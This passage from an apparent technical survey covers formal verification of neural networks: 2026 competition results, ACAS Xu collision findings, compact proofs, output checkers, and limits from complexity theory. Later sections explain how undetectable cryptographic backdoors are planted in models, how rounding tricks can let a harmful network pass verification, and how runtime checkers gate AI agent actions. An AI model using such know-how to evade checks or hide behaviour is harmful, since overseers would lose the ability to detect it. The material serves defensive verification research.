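NeuralSAT adds a technique from logic solvers. When it finds that a combination of ReLU states is impossible, it records the combination and skips every later case that contains it.

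### Why some problems must be slow

Katz and colleagues proved in their Reluplex paper that deciding whether a counterexample exists to a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete. Their proof translates 3-SAT problems into questions about networks. A 3-SAT formula has variables that are true or false and a list of clauses, each of which names three conditions and requires at least one of them to hold. The problem is to decide whether any assignment of the variables satisfies all the clauses.

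To translate the formula into a network, let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The clause "a or b or not c" fails only when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1. For inputs of 0 and 1, ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. With one such ReLU per clause, the network's first output can be 1 minus the number of failed clauses, which is 1 only if the assignment satisfies the whole formula.

The network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so a second output has to rule those out. This output is the sum of ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all variables x. Each term is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between, so the sum is 0 only when every variable is 0 or 1. The property to verify is that the first output never reaches 1 while the second is 0. A counterexample is an assignment that satisfies the formula, and a proof shows that no such assignment exists.

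A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore quickly solve every 3-SAT formula, along with the thousands of scheduling, routing and design problems that translate into 3-SAT. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists. All known complete verifiers take exponential time in the worst case. With 50 undecided ReLUs, there can be 2⁵⁰ cases, about a million billion. The difficulty arises even in networks with one hidden layer, which is enough to encode any 3-SAT formula.

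The result concerns the worst case, and many practical problems are far easier. One reason is that most combinations of ReLU states cannot occur in a network with few inputs. A single layer of 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ conceivable combinations, roughly 10⁹⁰, but with only five inputs, at most about 20 billion can occur. Another reason is that bounds often settle whole branches at once. Ladner and colleagues included 100 translated 3-SAT formulas, with between 2 and 100 variables, in the 2026 verifier competition, and four tools solved all of them.

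### The 2026 competition

The VNN-COMP competition is the best public evidence of what these tools can do. In July 2026 its organisers ran 13 tools on 3,373 problems in 24 main benchmarks, and several of them on another 245 problems in an extended track. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, often around 100 seconds. Every tool ran on rented hardware of equal cost, with at most one GPU.

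The best tool on each benchmark receives 100 points and the others receive proportionally fewer, so a benchmark of 12 problems counts as much as one of 1,080. Tools get no extra points for speed as long as they finish in time. Participants propose many of the benchmarks and vote on which ones enter the main track. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24, alone or with others, which probably helps its ranking somewhat.

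| Tool | Score | Proved | Violated | Share of problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 94% |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92% |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 78% |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 59% |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 46% |

SuperSimple, which finished ninth, is a deliberately basic tool that attacks the network and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting cases. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs, so case splitting matters mostly for proofs. The difference looks larger here than it would on everyday problems, because the designers of some benchmarks removed problems that plain CROWN could solve.

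Vibecheck came a close second in its first year and received no penalty for a wrong answer. Two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

Kaulen and colleagues report that seven tools competed in 2025, on 16 main benchmarks and nine extended ones. α,β-CROWN won, as it has every year since 2021. NeuralSAT dropped from second place to fourth, although the two competition reports list the same version of its code. Scores from the two years are not comparable because many of the benchmarks changed.

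### What makes a network hard to verify

The next table gives α,β-CROWN's results on nine of the main benchmarks. Parameters are the numbers a network learns in training.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 2 | 17,000 to 67 million | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 30 | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
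| Image generation | 5 | 500,000 to 68 million | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 photograph classifier | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

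The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The largest network, VGG-16, has 138 million, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, though some of them allow only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers have about 2,000 times fewer parameters, yet the same tool could not solve 77 of their 200 problems. For ReLU networks, difficulty depends much more on how many ReLUs remain undecided after the first bounds. That number depends on the size of the domain and the network's training.

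The number of splits even depends on how the network expresses its function. If a number z always lies between 1 and 3, a ReLU applied to it is always on and needs no split. But z also equals 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z), and each of these ReLUs can be on or off. A benchmark called Relusplitter uses similar rewrites to make old problems harder without changing the function. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved all 120 of its problems, while PyRAT solved 94.

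Verification of the aircraft networks has become much faster since Reluplex. In the original experiments, a single property took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 properties within a limit of 116 seconds each, but no tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks. Those networks restrict most of their weights to 1 or −1 and contain steps whose output jumps between two values, so a small change of input can have a large effect.

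Case splitting also limits certified training, which produces networks that are easier to verify. Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained six such networks and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 runs. For one wide network, trained to withstand changes of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, it proved robustness on 60.28% of the images and timed out on another 14.33%. A narrower network had a certified accuracy of 66.04%, with 6.58% timeouts. The wider network may well be more robust, but too many images are undecided to tell from the certified figures.

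### Transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind language models, are harder to verify because they multiply computed values together and contain other curved functions that can't be split into a finite number of linear cases. The competition's two vision transformers are very small, with two or three layers, and their designers replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with one that is easier to verify. The networks label only about 60% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. The property to be verified is that the label stays the same when every colour value may change by up to 1/255.

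α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties, Vibecheck 111, PyRAT 70 and NeuralSAT 63. A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200. No other tool contradicted it, but this is weak confirmation, because the designers had removed nearly all images for which they could find a counterexample. On such a set, a faulty verifier that always answers "proved" would score full marks too. ACT also received ten penalties on other benchmarks, so its result needs an independent check before anyone treats it as a breakthrough.

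Having few inputs helps here too. Some networks in the image-generation benchmark also contain vision transformers, but they have only five inputs, and two tools settled 20 of the benchmark's 21 problems.

### Memory

Even a fast verifier has to fit its calculation into a GPU's memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two ways of spreading the work over two GPUs, both borrowed from methods for training large models. The first divides each layer's weights and the matrices of CROWN's backward pass between the GPUs. For a network with a hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, this cut peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes per GPU. But in deeper networks this method relies on interval bounds for some neurons, which caused the loose results described earlier.

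The second way divides only the stored weights and reassembles each layer just before the GPU uses it. The bounds are bit-for-bit identical to those from a single GPU. On wide networks, peak memory fell by 34 to 39%, for instance from 14.8 to 9.8 gigabytes.

But this saving disappears during case splitting, because each open case has its own slope for each undecided ReLU and the GPU holds thousands of cases at once. For a small digit classifier with 1.5 megabytes of weights, the slopes took about 1.5 gigabytes, and dividing the weights slightly increased peak memory. One of the competition's vision transformers, with 0.3 megabytes of weights, needed a gigabyte. On a larger CIFAR-100 network with 95 megabytes of weights, the slopes took more than 4 gigabytes even though the proof needed no splits.

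A verifier can use less memory by holding fewer cases at a time. On the digit classifier, reducing the batch from 4,096 cases to 512 cut memory from 1,537 to 212 megabytes but required more rounds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin propose dividing the slopes between GPUs as the next step. That would allow larger problems, but the number of cases would still grow exponentially.

### When the proof is correct and the program still fails

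Most proofs ignore rounding, and the resulting error need not be small. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million again. Now change the example network to

y′ = y + x₁ − (ReLU(x₁ + 10⁸) − 10⁸).

In exact arithmetic, the bracket equals x₁, so y′ = y, and the proof that the output is at most 2.5 still holds. In 32-bit arithmetic, x₁ + 10⁸ rounds to 10⁸, so the bracket becomes 0 and the program outputs 3 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. Training is unlikely to produce such weights by accident, but someone who wanted a harmful network to pass verification could put them in. The order of additions can also change the result, so the same network may give slightly different outputs on different hardware.

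Rounding also affects what counts as a counterexample. In earlier competitions, the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a small tolerance. The earlier claim that y is at most 1.5 where x₁ is at most 0.5 is true. The point x₁ = 0.50001, x₂ = 1 lies just outside that domain and gives y = 1.50001. With a tolerance, it could count as a counterexample, and one tool could then "refute" what another had correctly proved.

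Since 2026, a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the domain. Ladner and colleagues run the network on that input with a fixed version of a standard program and check the output. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid, and any tool that reported a proof is wrong. If the output violates the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the organisers do not penalise tools that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their reference program also rounds, so borderline cases have no answer that holds on every machine.

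A verifier can account for rounding errors by widening its bounds at each step by the largest error that step could introduce. PyRAT's developers claim this kind of soundness for runs on ordinary processors, though the tool also uses GPUs to handle large networks. Engineers can instead prove a stricter limit than they need, with the difference as a margin. They must still show that the margin exceeds the accumulated error. In the modified network above, a margin of 0.4 would have been too small.

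Verifiers also contain ordinary bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in 2026 gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such answer, NeuralSAT had 94 and a new tool called Agate had 955. Agate's developer traced his poor result partly to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The published totals do not separate such failures from false proofs, which are the dangerous errors. ACT tests its own code for bugs that could cause false proofs by running the network on sample inputs and checking that every value lies within the computed bounds. This test can reveal a bug but cannot show that there are none.

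The more thorough remedy is a proof certificate, a record of the proof that a small independent checker of the kind Dalrymple and colleagues describe could check. For the claim y ≤ 2.5, the certificate would list the three final cases and, for each, the linear inequality that bounds y. The checker would confirm that the cases cover every combination of ReLU states and that each inequality follows from the network's weights, using exact fractions to avoid rounding. Ladner and colleagues want the competition to require such certificates as a longer-term goal.

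Certificates may be very large, since a proof with a million cases needs an entry for each. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, no format can always avoid this, because some true properties of ReLU networks have no short proof. Checking a certificate in exact arithmetic shows only that the mathematical function has the property, so the modified network would pass and still output 3 when it runs.

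## Guarantees for every possible input, and where they are impossible

Claims about every possible input are rare, and most of those that researchers have tried to prove concern networks with few inputs, domains small enough to enumerate, or systems designed with the proof in mind.

### Five inputs: the ACAS Xu aircraft networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed. Its designers first stored the advice in a table of over 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, and later trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in under 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's relative heading, and both aircraft's speeds. The previous advice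 and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks runs.

Only one of the ten properties that *Reluplex* (2017) tested covers every input the networks can receive, even though the networks seem well suited to such exhaustive claims. Each of their five inputs has a fixed range, so all possible inputs lie in a five-dimensional box. Distance, for example, runs from 0 to 60,760 feet, beyond which the system always reports "clear of conflict". The table gives six of the ten properties, with the share of the box's volume that each covers, calculated from the limits in its formal definition.

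| Property | Share of the box | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 1 in 5,000 | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 |
| If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is not "clear of conflict" | 1 in 40 million | Proved for 42 networks |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is a strong right turn | 1 in 180 million | Proved for 1 network |
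| If the intruder is far enough away, the advice is "clear of conflict" | 1 in 2,000 | Proved for 1 network |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was weak left, the advice is weak left or "clear of conflict" | 1 in 900 | Violated |
| If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | All of it | Timed out |

The written descriptions are much broader than the formulas. The description of the fourth property seems to cover every distant intruder, but the formula also requires the intruder to fly in almost exactly the opposite direction, within about 0.3 degrees. Someone who read only the description would overestimate the domain by a factor of more than a thousand.

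The last property applies to every possible input, but only for one of the 45 networks. Reluplex could not settle it in 2017, but three tools settled it, along with other aircraft properties, in the 2026 competition run by Ladner and colleagues.

None of the ten properties requires the aircraft to avoid each other. To test whether they do, Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, combined the networks with equations for the aircraft's motion and considered the full range of speeds and directions. They favoured the system by assuming perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. The claim they tested therefore covers every starting condition but only one kind of intruder behaviour.

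Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks, so each network had finitely many possible inputs. They divided all possible collisions into 1,267,200 groups and worked backwards from each, one second at a time. At every step, they ran the networks on the grid points that could have come before and kept those where the advice led towards the collision. If the search reached a point where the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, they could have started at a safe distance and still collided.

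The search usually found such a case within a minute. The original networks, without rounding, also produced a collision from the same starting point. In one case the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turned it back. Bak and Tran then restricted the aircraft's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. For that range they proved that the rounded system avoids all collisions at the one-second intervals they checked. The proof involved 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. At 964 feet per second, the original networks could still cause a collision.

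Random testing would have made the system look much safer. Bak and Tran found an average of 17 collisions per 1.5 million simulated encounters at constant relative altitude. When the relative altitude changed, they found about one per 21 million. All of those collisions involved an aircraft flying slower than 343 feet per second, so the simulations did not reveal the failure at 964 feet per second.

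### Claims that compare two inputs

Some exhaustive claims cover networks with many more than five inputs. Fukuda and colleagues call a network globally robust if any two inputs in its entire rectangular input space that differ by at most ε give outputs that differ by at most δ. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) applies a verifier for this property to the ACAS Xu networks and to a network for wearable sensors with 561 inputs, each between −1 and 1.

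Global robustness has to limit changes in the scores, because no useful classifier could keep its label fixed under every small change to the input. If a classifier uses two labels, the label must switch somewhere between an input with one label and an input with the other, and two inputs on either side of that point can be arbitrarily close. Global robustness is also a weak requirement, since a network that always outputs 0 satisfies it.

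### Enumeration and compact proofs

Running the system on every input settles a claim about a finite domain. This works for any architecture and avoids the gap between exact mathematics and rounded arithmetic, since the test runs the real program. Its only weakness is that there may be too many inputs to test.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for shorter proofs. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, which is few enough to check every one. Doing so shows that the models are right on 99.92% of inputs on average and wrong on about 13,000. The claim that such a model always finds the largest number is therefore usually false, so they proved lower bounds on accuracy instead. A bound on accuracy is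 a specified-strategy claim, in which the strategy draws every input with equal probability, but the proof accounts for all the inputs and involves no sampling.

The shorter proofs depend on knowing how the model works. Each model has one attention head, which sets the weight given to each number in the input. Gross and colleagues found that a number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as a number that is smaller by one, and that the model then copies the number with the most weight. The head uses the last number in the input to compute the weights, but that number hardly affects them.

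One proof uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. For example, the model is certain to get the input 12, 50, 31, 8 right if it is right on every simpler version of it, such as 50, 31, 31, 8. Each simpler version keeps the largest number, 50, and the last number, 8, and fills the other places with copies of at most one further number from the input. The proof can therefore cover all inputs by checking only these simpler sequences, whose number grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, while the number of full inputs grows with its fourth power. It saves further work by assuming the worst case for the order of the numbers.

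| Proof | Proved accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 99.92% | 141 trillion |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Also treat all sufficiently small numbers as one group | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, without allowing for a shared variable | 34.9% | 2 million |

The second proof needs about four million times less arithmetic than enumeration, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. That gap represents about 790,000 inputs on which the model is nearly always right but the proof fails to establish it. The difference in arithmetic grows with input length. If each input had ten numbers, enumeration would have to check 64¹⁰ inputs, about a billion billion, while the arithmetic for the second proof would grow only about sixfold.

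The last two rows differ because of the same kind of error that makes interval bounds loose. The proof bounds two parts of the calculation separately, although both depend on the same number in the input, so the two worst cases may assume different values for that number. Gross and colleagues moved most of the shared dependence into one of the two parts, which doubled the proved accuracy with almost no extra computation.

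Larger models are harder to verify. The main pattern in a model's weights usually comes with small, unexplained irregularities. A proof must assume that the errors from these irregularities combine in the worst possible way, and over several multiplications the assumed error can become far larger than the real one. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix in the attention calculation separately, they got a worthless bound on accuracy. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel in practice.

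Later work has extended the method without removing this obstacle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives a formal proof of how a layer of ReLUs helps a small model do clock arithmetic, a step that earlier explanations had left as a black box. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) addresses the need to write each proof by hand. Its method trains a second network, a crosscoder, to describe the first network's internal values as combinations of recurring features, and a general recipe turns that description into a proof. If ε is the error of the description at one layer, the bound for the next layer is

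Kε + t,

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference and t is the new error at that layer. Repeated multiplication by K makes the bound grow. On a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the bounds carry information about single layers but none about the whole model. Compact proofs thus remain a result about very small models, and their more immediate use may be to measure how well researchers understand a network: a wrong or vague explanation yields a weak bound.

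### Networks with built-in limits

Engineers can also choose an architecture that satisfies an exhaustive claim whatever its training data. One option is a global Lipschitz limit. A function f has Lipschitz constant K if, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs. A network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so a designer can control it by limiting each layer.

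In the example network, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), let distance mean the largest change in either input. If neither input changes by more than ε, each sum changes by at most 2ε. ReLU never enlarges a difference, so y changes by at most 4ε and K = 4 is a valid limit. (The smallest valid constant is 2, because the calculation again ignores the cancellation of x₂.)

A finite number of tests can prove a claim about infinitely many inputs if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. For example, we can prove that y is at most 2.5 on the full square by running the network on an 11 by 11 grid of points spaced 0.2 apart. The largest output on the grid is 2. Every point of the square is within 0.1 of a grid point in each direction, so y is at most 2 + 4 × 0.1 = 2.4 everywhere. This proof takes 121 runs and doesn't need the case splitting that bound propagation needed for the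 same claim. However, the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of input variables, and five variables would need 161,051 points.

A limit on how fast a classifier's scores can change gives a guarantee without checking a grid of inputs. Suppose the difference between any two scores has Lipschitz constant K, and the winning score leads by m. Then moving the input by less than m/K cannot change the label. This holds for every input, and computing m/K for a new input takes a single run of the network. However, m/K may be tiny, and the label may be wrong.

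Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, argue that global Lipschitz limits suit transformers badly. The limits concern distances between the numerical codes for words, which correspond poorly to differences between texts, and they become looser with every layer. They also prevent the sharp attention that transformers need for exact tasks. To tell 40 from 39, for example, the models of Gross and colleagues must give one much more weight than the other, and a strict limit would shrink that difference. Even a perfect limit could be undesirable for text, since adding "not" to an instruction should change the response a great deal.

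Monotone networks guarantee that raising an input never lowers the output. A designer can ensure this by allowing only non-negative weights and activation functions that never decrease, such as ReLU. Over a box of inputs, the output is then highest at the corner where every input is highest and lowest at the corner where every input is lowest, so two runs of the network give the exact bounds. Interval arithmetic is also exact for such networks, because every neuron's worst case occurs at the same corner. Monotonicity in only some of the inputs still reduces the search. The example network never decreases as x₁ rises, so its maximum over the square can be found on the edge x₁ = 1 by searching over x₂ alone.

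The restriction makes sense for some tasks, such as malware detection. If a detector's score can only rise as a program gains features, an attacker can't hide malicious code by adding harmless code. But the restriction is unsuitable for steering, because increasing an input may require a turn in either direction.

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) proves two properties of a set of rules that rates the security of AI projects. An assessor scores each protective measure from 0 to 3, and the rules use these scores to calculate how feasible various attacks are. For every possible combination of scores, the rules give an answer within the permitted range, and stronger protection never makes an attack look easier (monotonicity). The proof covers only the rules, and people still inspect the projects, assign the scores and decide which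 measures count against which attack.

### A checker on every output

A system can satisfy an exhaustive claim even if its network does not. Let f be the network, C a checker that accepts or rejects each output, and s a fallback. The combined system is

g(x) = f(x) if C accepts (x, f(x)), and g(x) = s(x) otherwise.

If C never accepts an output that violates the property P, and s always satisfies P, then g satisfies P for every input. The proof assumes nothing about f, so f can be arbitrarily large and opaque. For some inputs in the full square, the example network outputs a y above 1.5. Adding a checker that replaces any such output with 1.5 guarantees that the system's output is at most 1.5.

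Checking each output works best when an answer is much easier to check than to find. Finding an assignment that satisfies a 3-SAT formula may take exponential time, but checking a proposed assignment takes one pass through the formula. An untrusted network can propose assignments, and every assignment that passes the checker is correct. The network may still fail to find one, so the guarantee covers the answers the system releases but not how often it releases them.

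*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) describes a related design from aviation, called runtime assurance, in which a trusted monitor with trusted inputs watches a complex function that could not pass certification by itself. The monitor has to detect danger from uncertain measurements, which may require logic as complex as the function's, perhaps even another neural network. In that case, proving the monitor safe is at least as hard as the original problem.

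The fallback can also be difficult to build. *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (2025) notes that a trusted system may not take over quickly or smoothly enough. In one of Bak and Tran's collisions, the system commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but its own aircraft was too slow to get clear. A checker that required a turn would have accepted that command. To prevent the collision, the system would have to act earlier, which requires predicting where the aircraft will go.

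Outside a cockpit, a system can have more options than a single fallback. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) proposes a policy that can allow an AI agent's proposed action, send it for human review or deny it. The system can also retry, switch to another component, escalate, defer or stop. Individual checks can return "unknown" as well as pass or fail. A guarantee for every input has to count "unknown" as a failure, because otherwise an action could go ahead unchecked.

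Some designs require the output to come with a proof. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) has a checker review each action a language model proposes. The checker is written in Lean, a programming language in which a small core program verifies every proof. It permits an action only if conditions on the state before and after the action provably hold. If part of a written answer fails its check, the system releases the most valuable set of claims that pass, records what it dropped, or declines to answer. Removing a claim may make a recommendation misleading if the claim qualified it.

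Koomullil tested the checker on unsafe file operations that he injected into a closed test environment. It blocked 67% of them, short of the 95% target he had set in advance, while a list of forbidden text patterns blocked 28%. The checker did not block any legitimate deletions. In the cases that got through, the proofs were valid but the conditions they established were incomplete, and the log showed which conditions needed to be extended. His certificates for written answers also depend on other AI components, which split the answer into claims and judge whether a source supports each one. If they misjudge a source, the checker correctly verifies a calculation that starts from a false premise.

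A checker makes an exhaustive proof far easier, but the proof can then cover only properties that can be checked from the output and the state of the computer. These include "the output is at most 1.5" and "the program deletes no file outside this folder", but not "this medical advice will not harm the patient".

### Verifiers that see only inputs and outputs

Anyone who tests an AI system over the internet can submit inputs and read outputs but cannot inspect the weights, so they have to treat the system as a black box. Agarwal and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, a sound black-box verifier must make a number of queries proportional to the size of the whole domain.

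A verifier that relies only on queries must query every input before it reports a proof, or it is unsound. Suppose it reports "proved" after querying every input except one. A second system could behave identically except that it violates the property on that one input. The verifier would make the same queries, receive the same outputs and again report "proved", this time wrongly. Choosing the queries at random does not help much. If the domain contains one bad input, testing a random millionth of the domain has a one-in-a-million chance of finding it.

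Testing every possible input is impractical for text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and 100 positions, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ inputs, or about 10⁴⁷⁰. Testing them all at a trillion queries per second would take more than 10⁴⁵⁰ years. An outside auditor who can only query a language model therefore cannot prove a claim about every input, however much computing power the auditor has, without knowing something else about the model.

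The bound does not apply to a verifier that can read the weights. The compact proofs cover 16.8 million inputs without running the model on each, and bound propagation covers infinitely many at once. The bound also does not apply if the auditor knows in advance how fast the output can change, as in the proof from 121 grid points, where the Lipschitz limit rules out the second system, with its isolated bad input. Establishing that limit normally requires access to the weights or a trusted record of how the network was built. Exhaustive claims therefore require inside information, and an auditor who wants to make one should ask for access to the model rather than a larger testing budget.

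### Rice's theorem

Critics of formal verification sometimes cite a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

The proof relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. For any program M, we can build a new program that first runs M and then, if M stops, outputs something forbidden. The new program is safe exactly when M runs for ever. An algorithm that could decide whether every program is safe would therefore solve the halting problem, and Alan Turing had already shown that no algorithm can do this.

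This argument does not apply to a fixed neural network, because it performs a set number of operations and then stops. On a real computer, it also has finitely many possible inputs, so trying them all would decide any checkable claim about its outputs. Even if the inputs are real numbers, case splitting can always settle a linear property of a ReLU network, as *Reluplex* proves for its own method. Such questions are therefore decidable, although answering them may take too long to be practical.

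The theorem becomes relevant when a network is part of a larger system. An AI agent that writes programs and runs them with unlimited time and memory can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can decide the safety of every program it might write. Stopping each program after a fixed number of steps removes this theoretical barrier, though checking the programs can still take a lot of computation.

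Even without such a rule, the theorem excludes only a method that gives the right answer for every program. A sound verifier can prove some programs safe and return "unknown" for the rest. A system that runs only the programs proved safe will never run an unsafe one, but it will also reject some harmless programs.

### Undetectable backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) shows that someone who trains a model can hide a backdoor so well that finding it would require breaking standard cryptography.

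The simplest construction uses digital signatures, which let software check who sent a message. The altered model treats one part of the input as a message and another as its signature, and changes its answer if the signature is valid. Only the holder of the secret key can produce valid signatures, so nobody else can find a triggering input by querying the model. The key holder can turn almost any input into a trigger by changing it slightly. This construction deceives only testers who can't see inside the model, because someone who can read its code could find the part that verifies signatures.

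A stronger construction hides the backdoor from people who have the weights. It applies to certain simple networks whose first-layer weights are random. The attacker draws those weights from a subtly altered distribution, and distinguishing it from the original would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

As a result, a fast, sound verifier must return "unknown" for nearly all networks of this type, including honest ones. Suppose it could often prove that small changes to an input never alter an honest network's label. It could never prove this for a network with the backdoor, because there the claim is false. Running the verifier would therefore distinguish many honest networks from backdoored ones, which the cryptographic assumption rules out.

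The result does not weaken a proof that a verifier has found. If a sound verifier proves that no input in a domain violates a property, then no backdoor can cause a violation in that domain, whoever trained the network. An exact solver could also find the trigger, but it would probably need exponential time. Testing and inspecting a finished model from an untrusted supplier may never be enough, but buyers can require a network trained to be verifiable, supervise the training or check each output. An output checker works equally well whether or not the network has a backdoor, as long as it can check the property.

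### The argument from Kolmogorov complexity

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) claims a more fundamental limit. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data x, K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a million random digits have high complexity because no program much shorter than the digits can print them. The paper combines an AI system's input, its output and the safety policy into one piece of data x, and writes P(x) for the statement that the output complies with the policy.

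Hasan proves that every sound formal proof system has a limit on n above which it cannot prove any statement of the form "P(x) holds and K(x) is greater than n". Suppose a system could prove such a statement for some very large n. A short program could then search through all proofs, stop at the first one for that n and print the x in that proof. The program needs to contain only the proof rules and n, which take little space, so it would be a short description of x. This contradicts the proof that x has no short description.

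Hasan concludes from this that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant behaviour above a given level of complexity. This does not follow, because a verifier only needs to prove that x complies. The theorem shows that a verifier can't prove both that x complies and that x is complex. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974 that the second statement alone is unprovable for large n.

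In the example network, suppose x₂ is 0 and x₁ is a number between 0 and 0.7 with a million random decimal digits. The input is highly complex, though no practical proof system could prove that it is. Simple arithmetic can still prove that the output meets the limit of 1.5, because the output is 2x₁, which is at most 1.4. Whenever a computation can check the policy, the record of that computation is a proof of compliance, however complex the data.

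Hasan's recommendation that every output carry its own proof of compliance also conflicts with the broader reading of his theorem. The remedy can work only if P(x) is provable for complex x, at least in the checker's proof system.

Incompleteness results affect claims about programs that may run forever, because some such programs never misbehave even though a given proof system cannot prove it. For a fixed network with finitely many inputs and a property that a computation can check, any true claim about all inputs can be proved by checking each one, so the obstacle is the length of the proof.

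### Designing systems for verification

Advocates of provably safe AI respond to these limits by arguing that engineers do not need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can build systems whose safety is easy to prove. Programmers already do this when they write critical software together with its proof, which does not require solving the halting problem.

The reply works against Rice's theorem, which rules out only a method that works for all programs, and against the query bound, because a designer has access to the weights. It works against backdoors only if the buyer can impose the design or check the result, because an attacker will not choose an architecture that exposes the attack. The worst-case difficulty of verifying ReLU networks also matters less if designers can avoid the hard cases.

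None of this shows that a verifiable system can do the same work as an unrestricted one. Certified training considerably reduces accuracy on photographs, and the compact proofs required detailed study of a model that picks the largest of four numbers. Output checkers avoid both problems but work only for properties that a program can check. The reply is therefore convincing for narrow components but unproven for general-purpose AI.

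ACAS Xu shows what the approach can achieve on a narrow task. Bak and Tran suggest keeping the rounding step in the finished aircraft system. The system would then behave like a large table, and engineers could check every entry, whatever the size or type of network. They expect this to reduce performance slightly. The networks would still need changes before a proof could cover all speeds, because the collisions that Bak and Tran found are real failures that a different verification method would not remove.

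## Deciding which inputs count as reasonable

Engineers usually cannot prove a property for all possible photographs or text, so they choose a smaller set of inputs, R, and try to prove it there. R must be defined by a box, a list of inequalities or a formula that generates its members, because a verifier cannot use a description such as "ordinary photographs of road signs". Whoever writes the definition decides what the proof covers, and the verifier cannot check whether that definition matches real-world inputs.

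### Balls around known examples

Local robustness is the most common choice. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, write the usual domain around an image x as

C = {x₀ : ‖x₀ − x‖∞ ≤ ε},

where ‖x₀ − x‖∞ is the largest change in any single pixel value. Mathematicians call this set a ball, although it has the shape of a box. Each colour value can move by up to ε, independently of all the others. A proof shows that every image in the ball gets the same label as x. If the network mislabels x, the proof extends the mistake to the whole ball.

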